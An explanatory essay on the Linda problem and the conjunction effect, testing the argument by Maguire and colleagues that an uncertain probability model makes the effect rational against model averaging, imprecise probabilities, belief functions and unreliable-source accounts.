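# Can the conjunction effect be rational when the probability model itself is uncertain?

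## The Linda problem and the argument from an uncertain model

The conjunction effect is the tendency to judge two things together more probable than one of them alone. Psychologists have studied it for more than forty years, mostly through a short problem about an invented woman called Linda. The effect is usually considered a mistake because it conflicts with the conjunction rule, a basic law of probability theory under which "A and B" is never more probable than A alone or B alone. A group led by Phil Maguire, a computer scientist at Maynooth University in Ireland, disagrees, arguing that the rule applies only within a fixed probability model and that people who read about Linda don't have one.

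### The problem and the basic result

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, gave 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia a description of Linda. She is 31, single, "outspoken and very bright", and has a degree in philosophy. As a student, she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students then had to tick the more probable of two statements. One was "Linda is a bank teller" (T). The other was "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" (T&F, where F is the claim that she is an active feminist). The conjunction, T&F, was ticked by 85% of the students. Half of them saw the statements in the reverse order, which made no difference.

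This surprised Tversky and Kahneman, who looked for an innocent explanation. Students who saw both statements side by side might have taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist", in which case their answers broke no law of probability. So Tversky and Kahneman asked 119 other students to rate each statement on a nine-point scale, which gave them no reason to read T so narrowly. T averaged 3.5 and T&F 5.6, and 82% of the students rated T&F higher. Then they reworded T as "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". Of 75 students, 57% still rated the conjunction higher and only 16% rated it lower. Misreading may therefore explain part of the effect, but hardly all of it. Statistical training helped more. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% rated T&F higher.

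The rate of the conjunction effect varies and is not always 85%. Costello and Watts (2017), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, put the range at anything from very rare to 80% or more, depending on the events. Rates can also differ greatly for the same story. Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, found the effect in 67% of 76 psychology undergraduates who rated statements about Linda. In their earlier study, which used the same stories and students from the same university, no story produced a rate above 34%, and they could not explain the difference.

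### The conjunction rule and its proof

Probability theory begins with a set of possibilities. A throw of two dice has 36, and an event is a subset of them. The event "the total is ten" contains 4–6, 5–5 and 6–4. Philosophers treat statements about the world in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) treats a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. "Linda is a bank teller" is then the set of possible worlds in which Linda is a bank teller.

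A probability measure assigns a number from 0 to 1 to every event in a fixed set of possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* sets out the conditions these numbers must meet, which go back to the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov in 1933. No event has a negative probability, the whole set has probability 1, and if A and B cannot both happen, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

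The conjunction rule follows in two lines:

> P(T) = P(T and F) + P(T and not F), since every bank teller either is or is not an active feminist. P(T and not F) is at least 0, so P(T) is at least P(T and F).

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 2% chance that Linda is a feminist bank teller and a 1% chance that she is a bank teller but not a feminist. The reader must then accept a 3% chance that she is a bank teller (T). The reader can consistently add that she is 90% likely to be a feminist (F), or that she is probably a feminist if she is a bank teller, but not that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. *How general is the natural frequency effect* gives the same result by multiplication. P(T and F) equals P(T) times the probability of F given T, which is at most 1, so P(T and F) cannot exceed P(T).

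The proof assumes little. It holds however T and F are related and however inaccurate the probabilities are, and it doesn't require anyone to imagine Linda as one of a long series of similar women. Tversky and Kahneman add that the rule also holds in several alternatives to standard probability, including possibility theory and the theory of belief functions. But the proof does need the same P on both lines and a single set of possibilities in which "feminist bank tellers" is a part of "bank tellers". Someone who wants to defend the 85% can challenge these two assumptions.

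### Effect or fallacy, and two kinds of test

"Conjunction effect" names a judgement that people make, and "conjunction fallacy" names the same judgement but implies that it is an error. Tversky and Kahneman had a fairly demanding standard for calling it a fallacy. They counted a judgement as a fallacy when most people who make it would agree, after an explanation, that they had made a real error, that the error was conceptual and not just verbal, and that they should have known better. Their interviews convinced them that the Linda problem met this standard, but not every remark they report fits it so neatly. One student accepted the conjunction rule and then said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion," which sounds more like someone who had answered a different question.

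As Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) recount in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and other critics argued that participants and experimenters understand "probability" and "and" differently. The objection from Maguire's group is more radical because it would hold even if everyone agreed on what those words mean.

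Experimenters look for the effect in two ways. In a direct test, the same people judge the conjunction and its part. In an indirect test, different groups judge them. Tversky and Kahneman expected people in the direct test to see that the conjunction can't be more probable than its part. They had 88 students without statistical training rank eight statements about Linda, including T, F and T&F, from 1 for the most probable to 8 for the least. Of these students, 89% ranked T&F above T, and the average rank was 3.3 for T&F and 4.4 for T. Another 86 students ranked lists that contained either the conjunction or its separate parts, and the average ranks were again 3.3 and 4.4.

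Results from more recent indirect tests are more mixed. Chandrashekar and colleagues recruited 1,032 people online and asked how many of 100 people like Linda would fit a label, with a different label for each group. The average answer was 9.9 for "bank tellers" and 18.8 for "bank tellers and feminists". The same people also read about James, a dropout from a bohemian family, but the effect did not appear in their answers about him. The average was 18.4 for "Republicans" and 15.2 for "Republicans and artists".

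An indirect test cannot show that any individual has contradicted themselves, because each person gives only one answer and the conflict is between the averages of two groups who read different material. In a direct test, one person sees both statements and still ranks the narrower one as more probable, so a defence of the effect has to apply to direct tests too.

### Representativeness

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people answer an easier question than the one they were asked. Asked how probable it is that Linda is a bank teller, people consider how well she matches their idea of a bank teller, which Tversky and Kahneman call representativeness. She matches it poorly. Adding feminism improves the match, even though it can only shrink the set of possibilities. To check this explanation, Tversky and Kahneman had a separate group of 88 students rank the eight statements by how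 closely Linda resembled the typical member of each class. Of these students, 85% ranked F above T&F and T&F above T. The average ranks for resemblance and for probability had a correlation of 0.98. When the experimenters dropped the description and called Linda only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone obeyed the conjunction rule.

A correlation that high leaves little doubt that people rank the statements in nearly the same order under both instructions, but it doesn't establish why. Eight averages don't show how any one person made the judgment, and anything that makes a feminist bank teller seem a better fit will produce the same order. Marshall and Meins tested the matching explanation by asking students to think aloud, expecting this to slow down quick matching. Over three stories about people, the average number of conjunction effects fell from 2.11 to 1.82. There was no reliable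 fall on a parallel task with poker chips, where students could have worked out the odds. These results give the explanation only modest support, because every student did the silent round first and the second round used new stories. In *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy*, Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2018) accept the correlation but dispute what it means. They suggest that people may rank by fit because that is a reasonable way to judge likelihood when they are unsure what Linda is like.

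### The argument in premises

The group had made its case earlier. Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2013), in *A Computational Theory of Subjective Probability*, presented it at the annual conference of the Cognitive Science Society, with a subtitle announcing a proof that the effect "is not a Fallacy". Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2014) put the paper online as a preprint under the same main title, and the 2018 article restates the case with new experiments. Stripped down, the argument runs like this:

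1. The description leaves a great deal about Linda open. Has she settled down since her student days? The reader has no idea.
2. Each statement changes the reader's picture of her. If she is a bank teller, she has probably settled down; if she is still an active feminist, she has probably not changed much.
3. These pictures are so different that no single probability measure for Linda exists.
4. The conjunction rule holds only relative to a single probability measure.
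5. So the rule does not apply to Linda, and someone who ranks T&F above T has not broken it.

Few people would dispute the first premise, and the second is at least plausible; Maguire and colleagues ran an experiment on it. The fourth is right in one sense, because the two-line proof uses the same P throughout. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise, which does not obviously follow from the first two. The wording also changes. In the preprint, Maguire and colleagues write that there is "no definitive probability measure function" for Linda; in the later article, they call the two pictures of her "incommensurable" and say there is "no single objective model".

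Maguire and colleagues illustrate their argument in the preprint with a lottery. Suppose the numbers 1 to 6 come up three weeks running. If the draw is fair, this is exactly as probable as any other series of three results. But anyone who saw it happen would stop believing that the draw was fair, and if someone has rigged the machine, the series might be quite likely. Maguire and colleagues argue that to give the series a probability, classical probability theory forces us to assume either a fair draw or a rigged one, even though nobody knows which it is. They think the theory is suited to cases like a die, where everyone understands the mechanism and would learn nothing more about it from another throw.

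The 2018 article relies more heavily on that image. In it, Maguire and colleagues say that classical probability assumes that outcomes are independent and that all observers share the same information. Kolmogorov's conditions include neither assumption. Cards dealt without replacement are not independent, but they still have a valid probability measure. Tversky and Kahneman say explicitly that people with different knowledge may assign different probabilities to the same event. If the conjunction rule fails for Linda, it must be because there is no probability measure, not because her job and politics are connected or her friends know more about her than the reader does.

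The argument so far gives no reason to prefer the conjunction. If no measure exists, "T is more probable" has no more support than "T&F is more probable". To supply a reason, Maguire's group separately proposes a measure called subjective likelihood, which is higher the less an outcome would surprise the observer and change the model. (The early papers call it "subjective probability", a phrase that usually means a person's degree of belief.) Openness alone cannot produce the effect, which almost vanished when the description was just a "31-year-old woman", even though this leaves far more open than Linda's philosophy degree and demonstrations do. The conjunction's appeal must therefore involve the clash between Linda's particular description and a job at the bank.

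### What "no single measure" can mean

A model here is a reasoner's probability measure over what a described person, coin or process may turn out to be or do. A reader of the Linda problem might be said to lack a unique model in at least four different situations.

The reader may have several models and a weight for each. In one model Linda has settled down, in another she has not, and each model has its own probabilities for T and F. The reader does not know which model is right, which is what "model uncertainty" ordinarily means, but might think the first is twice as likely as the second. The lottery example has the same structure if one is willing to assign a probability to the draw being rigged.

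The reader may instead have several models and no probabilities to weight them by. The standard illustration is an urn of ninety marbles, thirty of them red and the rest blue or yellow in unknown proportion. The chance of drawing blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3, and a cautious person may decline to favour any of these values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such a person's beliefs as a "credal committee", in which each member holds a different probability measure. A reader who has no idea how likely Linda is to have settled down is in a similar position.

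A third possibility is that the reader has one model at a time, but it changes when the reader meets a statement. The standard rule for such a change is conditionalisation, which says that when a person learns E and nothing else, their new probability for X becomes P(X and E) divided by P(E). Whether this rule fits the Linda problem depends on what the reader has learned. Maguire and colleagues discuss what we would infer "if we find out that Linda is a bank teller", but participants in the experiment only see those words in a list of options. Seeing them might also affect how participants think of Linda, but it is a different event from learning that she is a bank teller.

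Finally, the two questions may not share a set of possibilities. Thinking about whether Linda is a feminist might change the state of mind in which a person then considers whether she is a bank teller, so that answering "yes" to both questions in turn is not a special case of answering "yes" to the bank question alone. Some researchers model judgement this way with mathematics from quantum theory, and *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) analyses the Linda data as one decision interfering with another. The word "incommensurable" fits this case best, though the talk of a settled and an unsettled Linda sounds much more like the weighted case.

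Whether the conjunction rule holds may depend on which of these senses is meant. Maguire's group does not separate them, and the third premise could be true in one sense while the fourth is true only in another.

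## The conjunction rule with several possible models

Suppose a reader has two models of Linda and thinks them equally likely to be right. In the "settled" model, she has calmed down since her student days, and she has a 10% chance of being a bank teller and a 1% chance of being both a bank teller and an active feminist. In the "activist" model, she has not changed. She has a 2% chance of being a bank teller and a 1.8% chance of being both, because if she does work in a bank, she is very probably a feminist too. The figures are only illustrative, but they fit Maguire and colleagues' account, in which a bank job is evidence that Linda has changed and feminism is evidence that she hasn't.

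### Averaging over the models

To get one probability for a statement, the reader multiplies its probability in each model by that model's weight and adds the results. For T this is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.06. For T&F it is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.018 = 0.014.

| | T | T&F |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in the settled model | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Probability in the activist model | 0.02 | 0.018 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.06 | 0.014 |
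| Weight of the activist model after learning the statement is true (before: 0.50) | 0.17 | 0.64 |

T stays ahead, and other weights would not change that. If the activist model has weight w, the average for T is 0.10 − 0.08w and the average for T&F is 0.01 + 0.008w. Even a reader who is certain that Linda is still an activist (w = 1) ends up with 0.02 for T and 0.018 for T&F. The same holds for any number of models. Write P₁, P₂ and so on for the models and w₁, w₂ and so on for their weights. Then

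> P(T) = w₁P₁(T) + w₂P₂(T) + … ≥ w₁P₁(T&F) + w₂P₂(T&F) + … = P(T&F),

because T is at least as probable as T&F in every model, and multiplying both by the same weight keeps them in order.

The average is also a probability measure. Its values lie between 0 and 1. It assigns 1 to the whole set of possibilities, since every model does and the weights sum to 1, and it is additive over mutually exclusive events because each model is. A reader who is torn between two very different pictures of Linda, but can say how likely each is, therefore has a single measure for Linda, so the third premise of the argument is false in this case.

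Maguire and colleagues would reply that this misses the point, since nobody knows which model is right. They ask of their lottery example in the 2014 preprint, "So what is the true probability of this sequence of events?" Averaging over the models gives a probability without assuming either a fair draw or a rigged one. Six numbers from 45 can come up in 8,145,060 combinations, so a fair draw produces 1 to 6 three weeks running with a probability of about 1 in 5.4 × 10²⁰. If someone thinks there is one chance in a billion that a fraudster has rigged the machine to produce 1 to 6 every week, their probability for the three-week run is very slightly over one in a billion, nearly all of it from the rigged machine.

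The rule holds here too. The same person's probability for 1 to 6 in the first week alone is about 1 in 8 million, far higher than for the whole run. Their probability that the machine is rigged rises from one in a billion to 0.8% after the first week and to over 99.99% after the second.

In 2009, Bulgaria's national lottery drew the same six numbers in two consecutive draws. Officials called it a coincidence, and a minister set up a commission to investigate. Maguire and colleagues, who recount the case in their 2018 article, call "biased draw" and "coincidence" incommensurable explanations. But we can compare them in the ordinary way, by how likely each was beforehand and how probable each makes a repeat. The minister reacted as one would expect of someone who had thought fraud unlikely but not impossible.

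The weights on Linda's models shift in the same way. If the reader learns that she is a bank teller, the weight of the activist model falls from 0.50 to 0.17, which is its contribution to the average for T (0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01) divided by the whole average (0.06). If the reader learns that she is a bank teller and an active feminist, the weight rises to 0.64, or 0.009 divided by 0.014. The second premise can therefore be right, since learning the two statements would change the reader's picture of Linda in opposite directions, but T would still be more than four times as probable as T&F.

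### Does probability theory exclude learning?

Maguire and colleagues argue that classical probability does not allow this kind of change. In the preprint they write that "no conceivable sequence of numbers" from a die could make us revise our beliefs about it, and that even after an endless run of ones, a fluke would remain "infinitely more likely" than a biased die. They attribute this to the theory's assumption that outcomes are independent.

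The claim about the die holds only for someone who was certain from the start that it was fair. Suppose I think there is one chance in a million that the die is loaded so that it always lands on one. Each roll of one then multiplies the odds that it is loaded by six. After eight ones in a row, those odds are about 5 to 3, and after ten they are about 60 to 1.

The theory also does not assume independence, as cards dealt without replacement show. In the book that set out the modern conditions, Kolmogorov (1933) covers conditional probability and Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising hypotheses in the light of evidence, before he introduces independence. He then turns directly to Markov chains, sequences in which each outcome can depend on the one before.

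Suppose a coin is fair with probability 0.99 and otherwise two-headed. The tosses are independent in either case, though only trivially if the coin is two-headed, since every toss is then a head. But an observer who does not know which coin it is should not treat the tosses as independent, because each one gives information about the coin. The probability of heads is 0.505 on the first toss. For the next toss, it rises to 0.510 after one head, 0.57 after four consecutive heads, and 0.96 after ten.

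The observer can assume that the order of the results doesn't matter. Two heads and a tail have probability 0.124 whether the tail comes first, second or last. Mathematicians call such a sequence exchangeable. Imperial College London's *The De Finetti 0-1 Representation Theorem* formally defines the variables X₁, …, Xₙ as exchangeable if their joint probability stays the same under every reordering, and an infinite sequence as exchangeable if every finite part of it is.

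Exchangeability is weaker than independence. *de Finetti Style Theorems With Applications to Network Analysis* (2021) illustrates the difference with a square made up of two triangles. One triangle is chosen at random, with equal chances, and all the points are scattered inside it. Taken alone, each point is equally likely to fall anywhere in the square, but once you have seen one point, you know which triangle holds the others.

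Bruno de Finetti proved in 1931 that every exchangeable infinite sequence of yes-or-no outcomes has this structure. Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, describes this as representing exchangeable beliefs as mixtures of independent coin-tossing experiments. Someone who has never thought about a coin's "true bias", but who thinks the order of the results is irrelevant, therefore has the same probabilities as someone who starts with a weighted set of possible biases and updates the weights after each toss. The result can fail for finite sequences. If a bag holds one red and one blue ball and I draw both, red-blue and blue-red are equally probable, so the order is irrelevant. But no mixture of independent draws gives these probabilities, because it would leave some chance of drawing the same colour twice.

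The averaging in Linda's case does not rest on de Finetti's theorem, because she is one person and not a sequence of tosses. But the theorem shows that learning about an unknown mechanism is a central topic of ordinary probability theory. It also helps to explain why the phrase "fixed model" is ambiguous. The observer of the suspicious coin has one fixed measure over all possible sequences of tosses, and that measure determines in advance how the observer's expectations for the next toss will change after four heads, ten heads or a tail. The conjunction rule applies to this measure, which stays the same as those expectations change.

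Bayesian probabilities meet Kolmogorov's conditions, so the conjunction rule holds for them too. Maguire and colleagues come close to conceding this in their 2018 article, which describes Bayesian probability as an extension of the classical approach in which a probability expresses an observer's state of knowledge and can be refined. That description is fair, but the rule still applies to an observer who expects to learn.

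### Probable outcomes and reassuring outcomes

An example in the 2018 article suggests why it seems so natural that an uncertain model should upset the conjunction rule. Maguire and colleagues compare the sequence HHHH with the longer HHHHTT. They point out that the longer sequence has less "randomness deficiency", because the two tails weaken the suspicious pattern of four heads. A sequence's randomness deficiency is how many bits shorter its description can be than its probability under the model would suggest. They grant that HHHH is more probable if everyone knows the coin is fair.

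HHHH is also more probable than HHHHTT when the observer doesn't know whether the coin is fair. With the suspicious coin, HHHH has a probability of 0.99 × 1/16 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.072. HHHHTT has a probability of 0.99 × 1/64, or about 0.015, because a two-headed coin cannot land tails. For the same reason, HHHHTT raises the probability that the coin is fair from 0.99 to 1, whereas HHHH lowers it to 0.86.

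So HHHHTT is more reassuring, but HHHH is more probable. An outcome's probability and its support for a model are separate quantities, and outcomes need not rank the same on both. Adding an event to an outcome can never make it more probable, but it can make it better evidence for what we already believed. For example, a thousand tosses with a typical-looking mix of heads and tails would convince almost anyone that a coin is ordinary, though the chance of getting that exact sequence was less than 1 in 10³⁰⁰.

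Probability and support also differ in Linda's case. T&F is less probable than T, but it supports the activist model, which is the picture most readers will have formed from her description. If the students in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments were reporting which statement agreed better with that picture, their preference for T&F was a sensible answer to a question about support and would not show that the rule for probability fails.

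A thousand heads in a row is just as likely as any other particular sequence only if the coin is certain to be fair. Maguire and colleagues omit this condition when they write that, according to classical probability theory, all particular sequences of that length are equally likely. For the observer of the suspicious coin, a thousand heads has a probability of about 0.01, vastly more than any given sequence with a tail in it.

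### Models without weights

All of this assumes that the reader can attach a weight to each model. But the description may not give the reader enough information to judge whether a settled Linda and an activist Linda are equally likely, or whether one is twice as likely as the other.

Economists often call this situation Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, where people can measure the chances, from uncertainty, where they can't. Maguire and colleagues instead use the term for uncertainty that results from a fundamental limit to knowledge and puts all observers in the same position, as in quantum decay. But physicists know the chances of radioactive decay very precisely, so Knight would have called this risk. The Linda problem with unweighted models is much closer to what Knight meant by uncertainty, although Maguire and colleagues contrast it with Knightian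 uncertainty. Also in 1921, John Maynard Keynes made the related claim that we cannot put a number on the probability of some arguments, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*.

In *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty*, Halpern (2018) uses a coin of unknown bias to show what can go wrong when people insist on a single probability. Suppose we set the probability of heads at 1/2, because we have no reason to favour either side, and treat the tosses as independent. We must then be more than 99.9% sure that a million tosses will produce between 498,000 and 502,000 heads, which is an absurd level of confidence if we know nothing about the coin.

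Assuming independence causes part of the problem here. If we instead give every possible bias equal weight, heads still has a probability of 1/2 on the first toss, but the chance of landing in that narrow range is only about 0.4%. But equal weights are also a choice, and someone who has no idea what the bias is may see no reason to choose them. Halpern instead keeps the whole set of probability measures, one for each possible bias, without weighting them.

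A statement then has a range of probabilities. Its lower probability is its lowest value in any model, and its upper probability is its highest. If there are infinitely many models, these are the limits of the range. With the settled and activist models, the probability of T ranges from 0.02 to 0.10, and the probability of T&F ranges from 0.01 to 0.018.

The lower and upper bounds for T are each at least as high as those for T&F. In the model where T is least probable, T&F is no more probable than T, so the lowest probability of T&F cannot be above the lowest probability of T. In the model where T&F is most probable, T is at least as probable, so the highest probability of T cannot be below the highest probability of T&F. Some people may prefer to answer with a figure between the bounds, nearer the bottom if they are cautious and nearer the top if they aren't. This also preserves the order,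 provided they are equally cautious about both statements. For example, someone who gives three quarters of the weight to the lower bound arrives at 0.04 for T and 0.012 for T&F.

The ranges for the two statements can overlap. Suppose the reader also considers the possibility that Linda took a job at the bank to campaign for equal pay there. In this "campaigner" model, T has a probability of 0.05 and T&F 0.045. The range for T&F now runs from 0.01 to 0.045, and that for T still runs from 0.02 to 0.10. T is more probable than T&F in all three models, though someone who saw only these ranges might conclude that the statements cannot be ranked.

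Halpern uses marbles to show that a set of models contains comparisons between probabilities that their ranges leave out. One bag of 100 marbles contains at most 50 blue and at most 50 yellow. Another bag of 100 contains blue and yellow marbles in the same unknown number. For both bags, the chance of drawing each color could be anything from 0 to 1/2, but we know that the two chances are equal only for the second bag.

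The conjunction rule still holds after new information arrives. Halpern conditions each measure in the set separately on that information and drops any measure that gave it zero probability. Each revised measure is an ordinary probability measure, so it obeys the rule.

This counts against the argument from an uncertain model. Not knowing which model is right leaves a great deal uncertain, including how probable it is that Linda works in a bank, but T is at least as probable as T&F in every model. If Linda has no single measure in this sense, the conjunction rule is one of the few things about her probabilities that the reader can still rely on.

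### Belief functions and the theory of hints

The conjunction rule also holds in the alternatives to standard probability that Tversky and Kahneman listed, including upper and lower probability. They did not prove this, but the rule does not require probabilities to add up, as the two-line proof assumes. It needs only a weaker property that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* calls monotonicity: if X is true whenever Y is, you should believe X at least as much as Y. Linda cannot be a feminist bank teller without being a bank teller, so monotonicity rules out a higher number for T&F than for T.

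Belief functions have this property even though they need not be additive. For the urn in which two thirds of the marbles are blue or yellow, a belief function can assign 0 to blue and 0 to yellow, since we have no evidence that either color is present, and 2/3 to "blue or yellow". These numbers break the addition law for probabilities, but the broader event still gets at least as much belief as each of its parts. Halpern shows that every belief function gives the lower probabilities of some set of measures. *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability* (Walley, 1999) likewise treats belief functions and possibility measures as special kinds of upper or lower probability, so the argument about bounds already covers both.

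Brachinger and Monney (2002), however, try to explain the Linda judgements with this same framework. In *The Conjunction Fallacy*, they argue that the theory of hints accounts for the judgements better than Tversky and Kahneman's heuristics, which critics have called too vague to count as explanations.

*Practical Uses of Belief Functions* (Smets, 2013) sets out this theory's definitions. A hint is a piece of information with several possible interpretations, exactly one of which is correct. The probability of each interpretation is known. Each interpretation narrows a question's possible answers to one or several. The degree of support for a hypothesis is the total probability of the interpretations that guarantee it.

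Suppose there is a 70% chance that Linda's description means she is still an active feminist, with nothing implied about her job. There is a 5% chance that it is meant to lead up to her being a feminist bank teller, and a 25% chance that it tells us nothing about what she does now. The support for F is then 0.75. T&F and T each have support of 0.05, because the only interpretation that guarantees she is a bank teller also guarantees she is a feminist.

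Any interpretation that guarantees T&F also guarantees T, so a single hint can give T&F at most as much support as T. An explanation based on hints can therefore rank T&F strictly above T only by comparing the support that one hint gives T&F with the support that a different hint gives T, or by comparing something other than support. Such an explanation may correctly describe how people arrive at their answers, but it would not show that a single body of evidence supports T&F more strongly than T.

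### What a reversal would take

Someone who judges T&F more probable than T must therefore be using different models for the two statements, or different weightings of the same models. Even that does not always produce a reversal. In the original pair of models, the lowest probability for T is 0.02 and the highest for T&F is 0.018, so T is more probable whichever model is used for each statement.

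The change of model that Maguire and colleagues describe would not make T&F more probable than T either. In their account, T brings to mind a Linda who has settled down, while T&F brings to mind one who is still an activist. Suppose the reader does judge T by the settled model and T&F by the activist model. If a bank job is evidence that Linda has settled down, T is more probable in the settled model than in the activist model, where it is already at least as probable as T&F. T is therefore still judged more probable, at 0.10 against 0.018, a wider margin than when the models are averaged. The order can reverse only if the reader judges T by a model that makes T less probable than the model used for T&F does.

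The campaigner model shows how that could come about, in what seems quite a natural way. When asked about T, the reader thinks of the activist Linda and answers 0.02. When asked about T&F, the reader wonders how a feminist might end up in a bank, thinks of the campaign for equal pay, and answers 0.045. But the campaigner is a bank teller too, so the reader ought to go back and raise the figure for T to at least 0.045 on that model. This is easy to do in a direct test, where both statements are on the same page. Leaving T at 0.02 would be defensible only if the reader had some reason to set the campaigner aside when judging T, for instance because they treated the wording of each statement as separate evidence about who Linda is.

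## When the statement itself is evidence

If a friend describes Linda and then says she is a bank teller, the claim sounds wrong, and the listener may wonder whether the friend is thinking of somebody else. If the friend says instead that she is a bank teller and an active feminist, the second claim sounds right, which may make the listener more willing to believe the first. In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann show that a coherent listener can react this way and give T&F a higher probability after hearing the longer report than T after hearing the shorter one. This doesn't violate the conjunction rule, because the rule compares the probabilities of two statements given the same evidence, and here the evidence differs.

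### A source of unknown reliability

In *Unreliable Sources and the Conjunction Fallacy*, Jarvstad and Hahn (2009) set out and tested Bovens and Hartmann's account, in which the listener does not know whether the source is reliable. A reliable source reports a claim if it is true and says nothing if it is false. An unreliable source decides at random whether to make the claim, regardless of its truth.

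Suppose that, from the description alone, the listener gives T a probability of 0.2 and F a probability of 0.9, and treats the two as independent. The source has a 0.5 chance of being reliable, and an unreliable source has a 0.5 chance of making any given claim.

The source could then report T in two cases. It may be reliable and T true, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, or it may be unreliable and happen to claim T, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. In the second case the report carries no information, so the probability of T is still 0.2, and the probability that the source is unreliable, claims T and happens to be right is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. The probability of T given the report is therefore (0.10 + 0.05) / 0.35, or about 0.43.

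Now suppose the source reports both T and F. A reliable source does this only if both are true, and the probability that the source is reliable and both are true is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09. The probability that the source is unreliable and happens to make both claims is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. Both claims are true in 18% of those cases, which have a probability of 0.0225. The probability of T&F given the two reports is therefore (0.09 + 0.0225) / (0.09 + 0.125), or 0.52.

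In general, let t and f be the probabilities of T and F before any report, ρ the probability that the source is reliable, and a the chance that an unreliable source makes a given claim. Then

> P(T | T reported) = t[ρ + a(1 − ρ)] / [tρ + a(1 − ρ)]
>
> P(T&F | T and F reported) = tf[ρ + a²(1 − ρ)] / [tfρ + a²(1 − ρ)]
>
> P(T | T and F reported) = t[fρ + a²(1 − ρ)] / [tfρ + a²(1 − ρ)]

In Jarvstad and Hahn's paper, the first formula has f in place of the first t, an error that would give T an impossible probability of 1.93. The equation they later use to work backwards from people's answers follows from the correct version, so the error does not seem to have affected their analysis.

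The third formula matters most for the conjunction rule. It gives the probability of T for a listener who has heard both claims. With these figures, that probability is 0.115 / 0.215, or 0.53.

| What the source has reported | Probability that the source is reliable | T | T&F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| T | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| T and F | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

T has a higher probability than T&F in every row. T&F comes out higher only if we compare T in the second row with T&F in the third. The listener is averaging over a reliable source and an unreliable one, and the conjunction rule still holds after that averaging, as it did for the settled and activist Lindas.

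The second column shows why the longer report does so well. An odd claim makes the listener doubt the source, whose chance of being reliable drops from 0.50 to 0.29. Adding a plausible claim restores some of that trust, which makes the odd claim more believable too. If the source is almost certainly unreliable, there is little trust to restore. When the listener gives the source only a 5% chance of being reliable, T has a probability of 0.22 after the shorter report and T&F has 0.21 after the longer one, so the conjunction does not come out ahead. F also has to be fairly plausible. With the other figures unchanged, the conjunction comes out ahead only if F's initial probability is above about 0.65.

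### One report or two

This argument depends on counting "bank teller and active feminist" as two reports. An unreliable source would have to arrive at each claim separately by chance, so the listener has some reason to think that a source who makes both is reliable. But someone who knows nothing about Linda might instead pick a whole sentence at random. If an unreliable source is as likely to say the long sentence as the short one, the probability of T&F is 0.135 / 0.34, or 0.40, which is below the 0.43 for T. Under that assumption, no choice of figures would make the conjunction more probable than T, because the calculation is the same for both sentences and gives a higher result for whichever was more probable beforehand.

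The appropriate assumption depends on how the source came to make the statement. If a friend is volunteering details about Linda, it seems reasonable to count a conjunction as two separate claims, since the friend could have stopped after the first. Counting two claims seems less natural for a questionnaire, where a researcher has written "bank teller and active feminist" as a single option.

### Is anyone reporting anything?

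Hartmann later defended the same idea in an article with Wouter Meijs about a man called Walter, who also works at a bank. They argue that, for suitably chosen claims about Walter, it is rational to give a conjunction a higher probability than one of its parts. Because this case resembles Linda's, they conclude that participants in the original experiment may have been assigning probabilities in the same rational way. Such an example can show that a coherent person could give the popular answer, but not that most people who gave it reasoned that way.

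The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka also thought that psychologists had misdiagnosed the effect. In *A Fallacious Fallacy?* (Hintikka, 2012; first published in 2004), he argues that such judgements need not be irrational. The journal printed the paper with a short reply by Isaac Levi, *Jaakko Hintikka* (Levi, 2004), which Jarvstad and Hahn cite as a criticism of how Bovens and Hartmann's account interprets the task.

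The interpretation is open to criticism because the Linda problem has no informant, and putting a statement on a list is not the same as asserting it. Tversky and Kahneman's list of eight statements makes this especially clear. It includes Linda being an elementary school teacher, a bookstore worker, a psychiatric social worker, a bank teller and an insurance salesperson. Anyone who took all of these as reports would have to conclude that the source could not be trusted.

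Jarvstad and Hahn offer a reason why participants might still be suspicious. Researchers in some fields of psychology often deceive participants, and people who have been in one such experiment are more likely to expect deception in the next. But distrusting an experimenter is different from treating each option as something the experimenter claims to know about Linda.

The account fits an indirect test better than a direct one. If the two groups in an indirect test treat what they read as information, they have different evidence, so answers of 0.43 and 0.52 need not mean anyone made a mistake.

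One of Tversky and Kahneman's results suggests that wording can change people's picture of Linda in this way. Different groups each rated one of three statements on a nine-point scale. "Bank teller" averaged 3.3, "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" averaged 3.9, and the conjunction averaged 4.5. The first two statements are true in the same circumstances, so the difference between their ratings must come from the mention of feminism. Tversky and Kahneman take it as a sign of how strongly feminism fits Linda. The ratings also fit the source account, since a defender of that account could say that a person who brings up feminism probably knows something about her.

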